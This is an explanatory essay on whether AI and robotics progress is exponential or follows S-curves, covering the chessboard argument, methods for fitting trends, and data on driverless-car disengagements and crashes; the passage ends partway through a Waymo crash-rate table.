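# How fast are AI and robotics progressing, and has an exponential inflection point arrived?

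## What do people mean when they say AI and robotics have reached an inflection point?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer programs that do things people need thought to do, such as following speech, recognising a pedestrian or planning a route. Robotics is the building of machines that move and act in the physical world, and many robots now use AI to perceive their surroundings and control their movements. Researchers have worked on both since the mid-twentieth century, and for most of that time the machines did poorly at tasks that any adult finds easy. Since the early 2010s, some economists and technologists have argued that this has changed for good. They say AI and robotics have passed an "inflection point", and that progress, once slow, will now be exponential.

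The best-known version of this claim comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who led the MIT Center for Digital Business at the time. They published it first in *Race Against the Machine*, an e-book of about sixty pages (reviewed in Wladawsky-Berger 2011), and then in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They set out to explain why American firms were buying equipment again after the 2007–2009 recession but not hiring. Some economists blamed stagnation, meaning a shortage of powerful new ideas. In a summary of the e-book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) argued the opposite, that innovation had sped up so much that many workers could not keep pace.

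By 2014 Brynjolfsson and McAfee were comparing computers to the steam engine. They wrote in the opening chapter of their second book, reproduced in WBUR's *Will Smarter Computers Lead To A Better World?* (2014), that computers had brought the world to an inflection point, "a point where the curve starts to bend a lot", and would do for mental work what steam had done for muscle. In *Are robots outsmarting us?*, an interview from that February, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) said that output per person grew by under 0.2 per cent a year for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution and by about 2 per cent a year after it. That cut the time it takes to double from some 350 years or more to 35. In the book they left open whether computers would bend the curve as sharply as steam, but in the interview they expected an effect at least as big.

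### The evidence of 2004 to 2011

Their main example was driving. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had ranked mental tasks by how far people can reduce them to rules. Arithmetic was at one end, and pattern recognition, where nobody can write the rules down, was at the other. Levy and Murnane illustrated pattern recognition with a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver responds to a constant stream of sights, sounds and touch, and they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce that behavior.

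A race held the same year seemed to bear them out. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set driverless vehicles a 150-mile desert course, and the best entrant covered 7.4 miles, according to Rob Norton in strategy+business' *Moore's Law is still changing everything*. Norton adds that Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit they had shared the general pessimism. Then, in October 2010, Google announced that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement, and more than 140,000 with only minor input from the person behind the wheel. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that the challenge "has largely been met", in a chapter that appears in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012).

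That was generous, because on Google's own figures the cars drove without any help for roughly one mile in 140. They also used detailed data Google had gathered for its maps, and a person sat ready to take over throughout. The announcement was good evidence that a computer could drive, but poor evidence of how reliably or where it could do so.

Two further examples involved language, which Levy and Murnane had also thought very hard for machines. In January 2011 the translation company Lionbridge announced the first corporate customers for GeoFluent, which translates online chat as people type. One firm tried it on conversations between its English-speaking staff and its Chinese and Spanish customers, and about 90 per cent of participants said the translations were clear enough to act on. These conversations were about one company's products, which made them easier to translate than general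 conversation. A month later IBM's Watson computer played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against the two most successful human contestants in the programme's history and finished with more than three times as much money as the runner-up. For each clue, Watson ran several searches over hundreds of millions of documents, generated 300 to 500 candidate answers, gathered evidence for each in parallel, and combined the scores into a ranking.

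By 2014 the list had grown to include 3D printers, speech recognition and humanoid robots, which Nextgov's *The Dawn of the Age of Artificial Intelligence* called "warm-up acts". But Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that machines were still bad at negotiating, leading a team, moving through the physical world and picking up objects.

These achievements are striking, but they are first successes selected after the event, so they don't show how fast the technology is improving. To find that rate, one has to measure the same thing in the same way over many years.

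### The chessboard argument

Brynjolfsson and McAfee used Moore's law and a story about rice to explain why so much had happened at once. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on the cheapest kind of chip to produce had been doubling every twelve months, and he predicted that this would continue. Later versions of the law usually put the doubling time at eighteen months.

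They got the story from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The inventor of chess asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares he has 2³² − 1 grains, about 4.3 billion, which is the crop of one large field and well within the emperor's means. In the second half of the board the total outgrows those means, and after all 64 squares he would have 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, about 18 quintillion, a heap bigger than Mount Everest.

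Brynjolfsson and McAfee placed computers on the chessboard by choosing a starting year and a doubling time. They started in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count information technology as a category of business investment, and assumed a doubling every eighteen months. On those assumptions, thirty-two doublings take 48 years and computers reach the second half of the board in 2006, as McAfee calculates in *The Second Machine Age*, a set of lecture slides named after the book. Google's car, GeoFluent and Watson all appeared within about five years of that date, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw them as early results of the second half.

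They granted that the question has no precise answer, and the date depends heavily on the doubling time and the starting point. With Moore's original doubling time of twelve months, the second half of the board begins in 1990. With two years, the figure the philosopher John Searle used in his review of Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books, it begins in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that year, so a writer looking for a turning point could have found 2022 as persuasive as 2006. Kurzweil counted from the first computers of the 1940s and concluded, in a passage reproduced in the online collection *book excerptise*, that the first half of the board was already finished as the 1990s ended.

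A more basic difficulty is that square 33 isn't special. Every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined, so steady doubling has no point at which the growth itself changes. A threshold appears only when the pile is compared with something else, in this case the emperor's granary, which it eventually outgrows.

Steady growth can produce sudden, astonishing results, and this is the best reading of the argument. Computing power grew at much the same rate for decades, and around 2010 there was finally enough of it for tasks like driving. Brynjolfsson told WBUR nearly this in 2012, saying that technology had been improving exponentially all along and was only then reaching the point of astonishing changes every year. This idea is coherent, but it differs from the claim that innovation has sped up, and the two books make both claims without separating them.

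The sum also counts transistors, and nobody had shown that driving or translation improves in step with transistor counts. Evidence in the book suggests a looser connection. It cites the computer scientist Martin Grötschel, who found that computers solved one standard optimisation problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms for a further factor of 43,000. The reviewer for the software site InfoQ noted that the book's explanation leaves out neural networks and deep learning, which let programs learn from examples, though these plausibly account for many of the advances.

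### Exponential growth, acceleration and the S-curve

Growth is exponential when a quantity grows by the same factor in each equal period. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, gaining more money each year than the year before even though the rate never changes. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, exponential growth is a straight line.

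Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate itself, so that the doubling time gets shorter. By Brynjolfsson and McAfee's figures, the Industrial Revolution was a huge acceleration. Most people who announce an inflection point seem to mean something of this kind. But people often loosely describe any exponential curve as "accelerating" because its yearly gains get bigger, even though its growth rate stays constant.

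An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 100 might grow to 2, 3.9, 7.5, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91 in successive periods. The first few values look like doublings. The biggest gain is from 39 to 56, as the curve passes its midpoint of 50, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. According to the calculus text *Concavity and inflection points*, this point is always at half the ceiling of a logistic curve, and some call it the point of diminishing returns.

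The mathematical name for it is the inflection point, because there the curve stops bending upwards and starts to bend downwards. This is close to the opposite of the popular sense. Someone who says that sales have reached an inflection point expects the fast growth to come; on an S-curve, the growth rate in absolute terms has just peaked. Taken literally, an AI that stood at the midpoint of its S-curve in 2014 had already made half the progress it would ever make. A purely exponential curve, meanwhile, has no inflection point anywhere, so "exponential inflection point" is, strictly, a contradiction. (Mathematicians do also use the term for a bend the other way, where growth that had been slowing starts to quicken. That is nearer to what the enthusiasts have in mind, but the chessboard curve does not contain one of those either.)

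Ceilings on growth are a practical concern. Searle reports that Kurzweil expected silicon chips to reach their physical limit in about 2020 and counted on another technology to continue the trend without a break. If that is how it works, a long exponential curve is a series of S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, and growth continues only as long as someone finds the next technology.

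### Capability, deployment and economic effect

It also matters what the curve measures. Capability is what a system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it. Deployment is paid or routine use outside tests. Economic effect is what that use does to output, productivity, wages and jobs. People easily mistake one for the next. For example, *The Economist* wrote that "Machines have mastered driving" in a review of *The Second Machine Age* quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lunchtime Must-Read*. Members of the public could not hail a driverless car until years later.

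The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this slide explains most bad forecasts about technology. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) describes four processes that run at different speeds.

- **Research.** A new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer, because there are many false starts and often one hard step that resists everybody. Brooks traces neural networks from a first mathematical model in 1943 to the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, and on to language models a decade later. Once the idea works, a gold rush begins, with major new variations on it every six months or so.
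- **Hype.** An idea can go from obscurity to the business pages very quickly and fade when the next one arrives. Brooks watched "AI agents" go from nothing in mid-2025 to most of the AI advertisements on San Francisco's buses. His list of past enthusiasms includes IBM's Watson.
- **Deployment at scale.** Software usually takes twenty years or more, even though an extra copy costs nothing, since some firms wait to see how others fare and some do not want to change how they work. Hardware takes longer because somebody has to build it, supply it and support it. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987. He now rides in driverless taxis run by Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, but finds their numbers tiny beside all the cars in San Francisco.
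- **Reshaping the economy.** Electrification, air transport and the shipping container each needed more than fifty years of continuous use at scale.

On this view, rapid news of laboratory advances is compatible with slow change outside the laboratory, and observers are most likely to announce an inflection point during the gold rush. Brooks's cycle lengths need some caution because he chose the cases they come from, just as Brynjolfsson and McAfee chose the successes of 2010 and 2011. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had thought their own time different in every one of his examples. That is a fair warning, but it provides no measurement of whether the cycles are getting shorter.

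On the last of his four scales, the two sides are closer than they sound. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expected the digital revolution to take decades, and they stressed that computers, like steam and electricity, bring benefits only once firms reorganise and workers learn new skills. The two sides disagree about whether the early demonstrations marked a change of pace, and about how large the eventual effect will be.

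Brooks is one of several sceptics, who doubt different things. He rejects the idea that a striking research result shows how soon a technology will change the world. According to McAfee, the economist Robert Gordon does not think the computer revolution measures up to the internal combustion engine, indoor plumbing or electrification. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens, economists at the Economic Policy Institute, argue that American data on productivity and investment show no surge of automation in the years when robots were supposedly spreading.

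To test the claim, one has to answer three questions about each set of data. Is the quantity growing exponentially, meaning by a constant factor in each equal period, or just rising? Has the growth rate increased, so that the doubling time is shorter? And do the data measure what machines can do, how many people and firms use them, or the resulting economic output?

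## How can one tell exponential growth from an S-curve?

Exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the early part of an S-curve is almost straight too. Most measurements of technology contain enough error to hide the difference for years.

### The two formulas

A quantity that grows exponentially follows

x(t) = x₀ · e^(kt)

where x₀ is the starting value, t is time and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k, so something that doubles every year has a k of 0.693. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln x(t) = ln x₀ + kt, a straight line with slope k.

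A log-linear fit estimates a doubling time by finding the straight line that best fits the natural logarithms of the measurements against their dates, then dividing 0.693 by the line's slope. The method gives a doubling time for any rising series, whether or not its growth is exponential.

The logistic curve has one more ingredient, a ceiling L:

x(t) = L / (1 + A · e^(−kt)), with A = (L − x₀) / x₀

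*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the equation for a logistic S-curve as x′ = k(1 − x/L)x, where x is the current level and L is the ceiling. The speed of growth (x′) depends on both the current level and the room that remains. When x is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1, so growth is nearly exponential. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still nine-tenths of its starting value, and it falls to half only at the midpoint.

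### Why an exponential has no knee

Writers on technology often look for the "knee" of an exponential curve, where it seems to turn from flat to steep. The physicist Theodore Modis points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the knee moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a chart whose axis stops at 1,000, the curve looks nearly flat until about year 7. On a chart whose axis stops at a million, it looks nearly flat until about year 17. Whatever the height of the chart, the curve climbs from a tenth of the way up to the top in the last 3.3 doublings.

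*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives a good example of how this misleads people, though Kurzweil draws a different lesson from it. In the 1980s the internet grew fourfold in two years, from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, and the public did not notice. A decade later it again grew fourfold in two years, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and everyone noticed.

### A worked comparison

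A second quantity also starts at 1 and has the same early growth rate, but it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

When an S-curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it lies about that same percentage below the matching exponential. If measurements are accurate to within 10 per cent, nobody can tell the two curves apart before about year 7. If they are accurate to within 25 per cent, nobody can do so until year 8 or 9. If they can be wrong by a factor of two, the difference doesn't show until year 10, when the S-curve has already passed its midpoint.

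Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that one knows the true exponential beforehand. In practice one estimates the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate hides much of the bend. A log-linear fit to the S-curve's own values for years 0 to 7 gives a doubling time of 12.3 months instead of 12, and every value lies within 4 per cent of the line. Extending the fit to year 10, when the quantity is half-way to its ceiling, gives a doubling time of 13 months. R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, is still 0.996 out of a possible 1. A researcher who saw that R² would probably report exponential growth.

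Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the total amount of crude oil produced in the United States over time. From 1859 to 1951 the two fitted about equally well, and they began to diverge only when cumulative production had reached around 20 per cent of the S-curve's ceiling.

A high R² is therefore weak evidence of exponential growth. The pattern of points around the line is more informative. If the earliest and latest points lie below the line and the middle ones lie above it, growth is slowing, even if the gaps are small.

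Fitting an S-curve to the data doesn't solve the problem either. Sandberg and colleagues show that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the midpoint. They also construct a family of S-curves that grow purely exponentially until they are halfway to the ceiling. Even an infinite number of perfect measurements taken before that point would not reveal where the ceiling is.

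When an S-curve is fitted before growth has slowed, its midpoint tends to land near the present and its ceiling near twice the current level. Geologists and forecasters have been predicting an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s, often from such curves, while production kept rising. In July 2020 one team put the eventual total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and larger measurement errors make this worse.

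Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound. This advice also applies to recent claims about AI. For example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to data running to November 2025 and estimated its midpoint at June 2025.

### Four traps in the data

On a test marked out of 100, a score above 50 cannot double. If a program starts at 50 and its errors halve every year, its scores are 50, 75, 87.5, 93.8 and 96.9. Progress seems to be stopping, although the error rate is falling exponentially. When scores flatten near the top of a test, one needs a harder test to find out whether programs are still improving. Because task length has no maximum, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans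 take, that a model completes 50% of the time.

Even with an open-ended unit, the choice of unit can determine whether growth looks exponential or linear. If a loudspeaker's power doubles every year, its power in watts grows exponentially while its level in decibels rises steadily by about three a year. Both descriptions are correct, but the choice matters a great deal for something like ability, which has no agreed unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's unit by estimating how hard each of METR's 228 software tasks is for 26 AI models and comparing that with the time the task takes a person. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from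 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both have multiplied their time horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that equal steps on METR's chart are not equal steps in difficulty, at least at the short end.

People also often plot a technology's inputs and draw conclusions about its outputs. Suppose that performance rises by a fixed amount each time computing power doubles, as playing strength roughly does in some games. If computing power doubles every year, performance rises by the same amount every year, so exponential growth in the input produces linear growth in the output. Steady linear gains may therefore depend on exponentially growing budgets, in which case they will slow when budget growth slows. Kurzweil's curves mostly show inputs. He forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around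 2023, but said this capacity was necessary, not sufficient, for human-level intelligence.

Finally, a short run of records can badly exaggerate a trend. Suppose something doubles every 12 months and is measured twice, six months apart. If the first reading is 20 per cent too low and the second 20 per cent too high, the apparent doubling time is five and a half months. If the readings are five years apart, the same errors give an apparent doubling time of nearly eleven months. Choosing the most impressive recent stretch of a noisy series in effect selects for errors like these.

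The choice of which systems to include has a similar effect. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to 2030 using a log-linear fit to 10 of the 32 models in METR's data, those with "gpt" in their names. The paper states this rule and plots all 32 models, so readers can judge the result, but a different rule would have given a different slope.

### Stacked S-curves: Kurzweil and Modis

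Progress as a whole need not follow an S-curve, even if every technology does. This is the core of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He holds that any particular method, which he calls a paradigm, grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and that people then find another method that continues the growth. Computing, for example, went through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and Moore's law describes only the last of these.

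Suppose each new method multiplies performance by ten before stalling, and a new one arrives every five years. On a logarithmic scale, each method appears as a step, and the steps together form a rippled line that climbs with an average doubling time of about 18 months. The overall trend stays straight only as long as new methods keep arriving on schedule and each multiplies performance by as much as the last.

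Ge and colleagues prove that the product of a fixed number of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then at a rate that falls as each curve passes its midpoint, and levels off after the last one.

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line, and found that the line bent upwards. By his reckoning, the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. This would be acceleration in the strict sense, because the growth rate itself was rising.

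In Kurzweil's model, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil considers the first assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. But if computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, so that each discovery helped less than the one before, then at constant spending it would grow linearly, rising by the same amount every year.

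The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the trends become clearer as he adds points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device of 1901 had better price-performance than those of 2001. This is a fair defence of the claim that computers improved enormously, but it doesn't support the claim that the doubling time shrank, which depends on exactly which machines represent each period.

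Modis agrees with Kurzweil that S-curves follow one another, but argues that the sequence is itself a larger S-curve, with steps that get bigger and then smaller as overall growth levels off. He adds that the steps are separated by slow periods roughly as long as the fast ones. The slow periods alone would not refute Kurzweil's argument, since they would only lower the average growth rate. The larger S-curve would refute it, if that curve exists and its ceiling is close.

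In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Modis argues that a trend that is beginning to look explosive must have reached 10 to 13 per cent of its ceiling, so it can grow to only seven to ten times its present size. At 13 per cent, the exponential is 15 per cent above the S-curve, a gap he considers hard to miss. The 10 per cent figure rests on an analogy with tree seedlings, which are vulnerable until they reach about a tenth of their full height. This estimate is much weaker than the rest of his case. He is right that an exponential has no knee, so the moment when a trend starts to impress people is no guide to how far it is from its ceiling. In the worked example above, the quantity is at 0.8 per cent of its ceiling in year 3, and nobody could tell from its growth so far that it wasn't at 10 per cent.

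His forecasts also show the bias towards low ceilings. In 2012 he thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and he expected it to level off not much above 67 per cent in the European Union. Both have since risen well past those levels.

Kurzweil's side has also had trouble with extrapolation. One of his central charts uses Modis's list of milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis found that an S-curve and an exponential both fitted the list well. The S-curve put the next milestone in 2033, while the exponential put it in 2009, with others in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change within about two years after that. Infinite change has not happened, though Modis allowed that the date could be wrong by more than 20 years. He also suspected that milestones may crowd towards the present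 simply because people remember recent events better.

Both men accept S-curves but disagree about whether new ones will keep appearing. Kurzweil cites as evidence that computing had already changed methods at least four times when he wrote, and he expected the pressure to find a new method to rise as each one neared its limit. But he concedes in his reply to Lanier that transport has levelled off at the top of its S-curve, mainly, he thinks, because communication has met much of the need for travel. A new S-curve doesn't always follow an old one, and the shape of the curve so far cannot show whether one will.

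### How to test for acceleration

Acceleration shows up as an upward break in the slope on a logarithmic scale. The usual test adds one term to the log-linear fit:

ln x(t) = a + bt + c · max(0, t − t*)

The slope is b before t*, the date of the suspected break, and b + c after it, so the doubling time goes from 0.693 / b to 0.693 / (b + c). If c is positive by more than chance would explain, growth has accelerated. If c is close to zero, the data are consistent with plain exponential growth, and if c is clearly negative, growth has slowed.

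The ordinary test for a break in a trend checks a single date, which must be chosen without looking at the data, for instance because a new method that people expected to matter was released then. Any noisy straight line seems to bend somewhere, so an analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the most dramatic one will find "significant" breaks in series that have none. An analyst with no date in mind can use a version of the test with stricter thresholds, or find a break in the existing data and check whether it holds in data collected afterwards.

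Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, recommends fixing such choices in advance and trying the method on simulated data where the answer is known. His own detector raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of simulated cases with little noise and 15 per cent with a lot. The advice is useful, but his detector looks for a positive third derivative, meaning that the absolute acceleration is itself increasing, and every ordinary exponential has one. The test should instead use the percentage growth rate.

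The noisier the measurements, the longer it takes to detect a change in growth rate. Suppose the doubling time falls from 12 months to 8, and there are ten yearly measurements with typical errors of about 20 per cent. If the break comes in the middle of the series, the estimated change in slope is about four times its standard error (the typical size of its chance fluctuations), which is convincing. If only the last measurement comes after the break, the change is about one and a half times its standard error, and chance alone quite often produces a change that large.

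## Have driverless cars improved exponentially?

Driving is a good first test of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's claim because it was their main example and engineers have published figures on it since the 1980s. The early figures come from single drives and races, which had different roads and different rules about human help. An annual series begins in 2015.

### From the autobahn to taxis without a driver

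Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university near Munich, fitted cameras and computers to a Mercedes van. In 1987 it drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn for about 12 miles, at up to 60 miles an hour. In 1995 a Mercedes saloon from his group went from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic, a trip of about 1,000 miles. The computers did about 95 per cent of the driving. The longest stretch without help was 98 miles, but a person stepped in every 5.6 miles on average.

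The same year, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed America in a minivan whose computer steered for about 98 per cent of the roughly 2,850 miles. They worked the accelerator and brake themselves throughout, so the figure is not directly comparable with Dickmanns's 95 per cent.

Both drives were mostly on motorways, which have clear lane markings and no pedestrians. The cars in the DARPA races had no one inside. In March 2004 the best entrant drove 7.4 miles through the desert. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. For the third race, in November 2007, DARPA built a mock town on a disused air base, with junctions, parking spaces and moving traffic. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course of about 60 miles, and Carnegie Mellon's winning car averaged about 14 miles an hour.

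The races are good evidence that engineers had solved a problem, but they don't show a growth rate. The distance rose from 7.4 miles to 132 in nineteen months, equivalent to doubling every four and a half months, but it was capped by the length of the course. A car that finished might have been able to go ten miles further or a thousand.

Google started its driverless car project in 2009 and hired engineers from the leading teams. In 2020 the project, by then called Waymo, opened a taxi service in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

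### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014 California has required firms that test driverless cars on its roads to report every disengagement. The rule, reproduced in WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*, covers cases where the technology fails or safety requires the test driver to take over immediately, but not routine handovers. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

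Each reporting year runs from December to November, except the first, which began in September 2014. The table gives Waymo's results.

| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | |
| 2016 | 5,128 | × 4.1 |
| 2017 | 5,595 | × 1.1 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | × 2.0 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | × 1.2 |
| 2020 | about 29,950 | × 2.3 |
| 2021 | about 7,950 | × 0.27 |
| 2022 | 17,060 | × 2.1 |
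| 2023 | 17,311 | × 1.0 |
| 2024 | below 19,234 | |
| 2025 | 19,234 | × 1.1 since 2023 |

Waymo (2019) gives the company's own figures for 2017 and 2018. The 2022 figure comes from a blog post by the chip designer EnSilica, *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*, and is less certain than the rest. The figures for the last few years come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. Consumer Watchdog reports only that Waymo did better in 2025 than in 2024.

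The series looks exponential up to 2020, and a log-linear fit to the first six values gives a doubling time of 15 months. The figure fell by nearly three-quarters in 2021, and in 2025 it was still more than a third below its 2020 peak. It rose by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate it would take about 17 years to double.

An exponential fit to all ten known values gives a doubling time of 3.2 years. However, the first value and the last two lie below the fitted line, while every value from 2016 to 2020 lies above it, which is the pattern slowing growth produces.

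Chance does not explain the fall in Waymo's miles per disengagement from 2020 to 2021. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in about 629,000 miles in 2020. Chance could easily have made that 16 or 26, but at the 2021 rate, the same distance would have produced 79.

A change of roads and vehicles better explains the slowdown in 2021. IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), by a technology consultancy, reported that the top three firms had more than doubled their performance every year since 2015 but improved it only 1.5-fold in 2021. Waymo had moved much more of its testing into San Francisco. The consultancy, quoted in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*, guessed that dense traffic and cyclists had proved very difficult. Waymo itself cited the introduction of a new vehicle.

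Two years earlier, Waymo had warned in a post that new territory would bring more disengagements, and called them "actually a good thing" because each one exposes a fault to fix. That is reasonable, but it means disengagement figures depend on where a firm tests as well as on how well its cars drive. In the same post, Waymo offered the doubling in 2018 as proof that the cars were getting better.

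The flat stretch since 2022 may also understate Waymo's progress. The California Department of Motor Vehicles announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) says that firms need not report disengagements on miles they drive under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Once Waymo could carry paying passengers in an area, the roads it handled best could drop out of the data, leaving tests of new vehicles and unfamiliar places.

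Dickmanns's car went 5.6 miles between interventions in 1995, Google's went 1,244 in 2015 and Waymo's went 19,234 in 2025. That distance doubled about every two and a half years in both periods. This is weak evidence of a steady trend. Dickmanns's team counted every intervention, which makes the later cars look better, but drove on motorways, which makes the later cars look worse. Nobody knows whether these two biases cancel out.

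### Why firms' reports are hard to compare

Each firm decides for itself what counts as a disengagement. The Robot Report describes a common case in which a test driver takes over and the firm then simulates what the car would have done otherwise. If the simulated car copes, some firms leave the event out and others report it. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for this reason. In 2023, AutoX, Cruise and Mercedes-Benz reported none.

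Small counts add to the problem. Zoox, which Amazon owns, averaged 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023, based on only four disengagements. In 2025 it averaged 60,682. Nuro, a smaller rival, fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean both firms' cars became about three times less reliable. Apple averaged around 118 miles in 2019 and about 142 in 2023.

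Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had a smoother curve than Waymo's and the clearest exponential improvement in these files. It reported 12,221 miles per disengagement in 2019, about 28,500 in 2020, about 41,700 in 2021 and about 95,900 in 2022, when it had nine disengagements in 863,111 miles. On average, the figure almost exactly doubled each year. But the cars were still not ready when, in October 2023, one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended the firm's permits, and General Motors later closed the business.

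The motor vehicle department warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. It proposes replacing them with measures such as hard braking, traffic violations and cars that get stuck. Researchers have not settled how much the reports show even about one company. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews earlier studies and finds conflicting results on whether disengagements fall as a company's cars drive more miles. One of those studies found an average of one accident for every 178 disengagements, so most disengagements do not involve a crash.

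### How often driverless cars ask for help

A car with an empty driver's seat has nobody aboard to take over. When its software is uncertain, the car can request remote assistance. A person in a control centre looks at pictures from its cameras and answers a question or shows it where to go, but the car still does the steering and braking.

Waymo now reports its remote assistance stops to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 of these stops in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or one every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

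If the need for help were halving every year, the rate would have dropped from 4.9 to about 4.1 in those three months. If it were halving every two and a half years, the rate would have dropped to about 4.6. The rate did not fall to either level. But two quarters are a very short series, and the driving changed between them. Waymo's cars returned to freeways partway through the later one, and the miles they drove with no ride assigned rose by half. Collisions, which include any contact, however slight, fell from 291 to 201 although the cars drove 18 per cent further. The new rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters the commission has published in this format.

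Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, wrote that the companies do not advertise how often their cars get help, but that the rate "is believed to be every few miles". The rate in the California filing is much lower. The two may not measure the same thing, because the filing lists stops and may omit cases where a car gets an answer while still moving.

Averages also don't show how bad the worst days can be. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that day they passed more than 7,000 dark signals. The requests backed up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. On an average day in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's staff handled about 73 stops an hour across California. If each took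 five minutes, about six people could do that work, but they could not have handled the requests during the power cut.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash record and a comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, and Waymo gives these rates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
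|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

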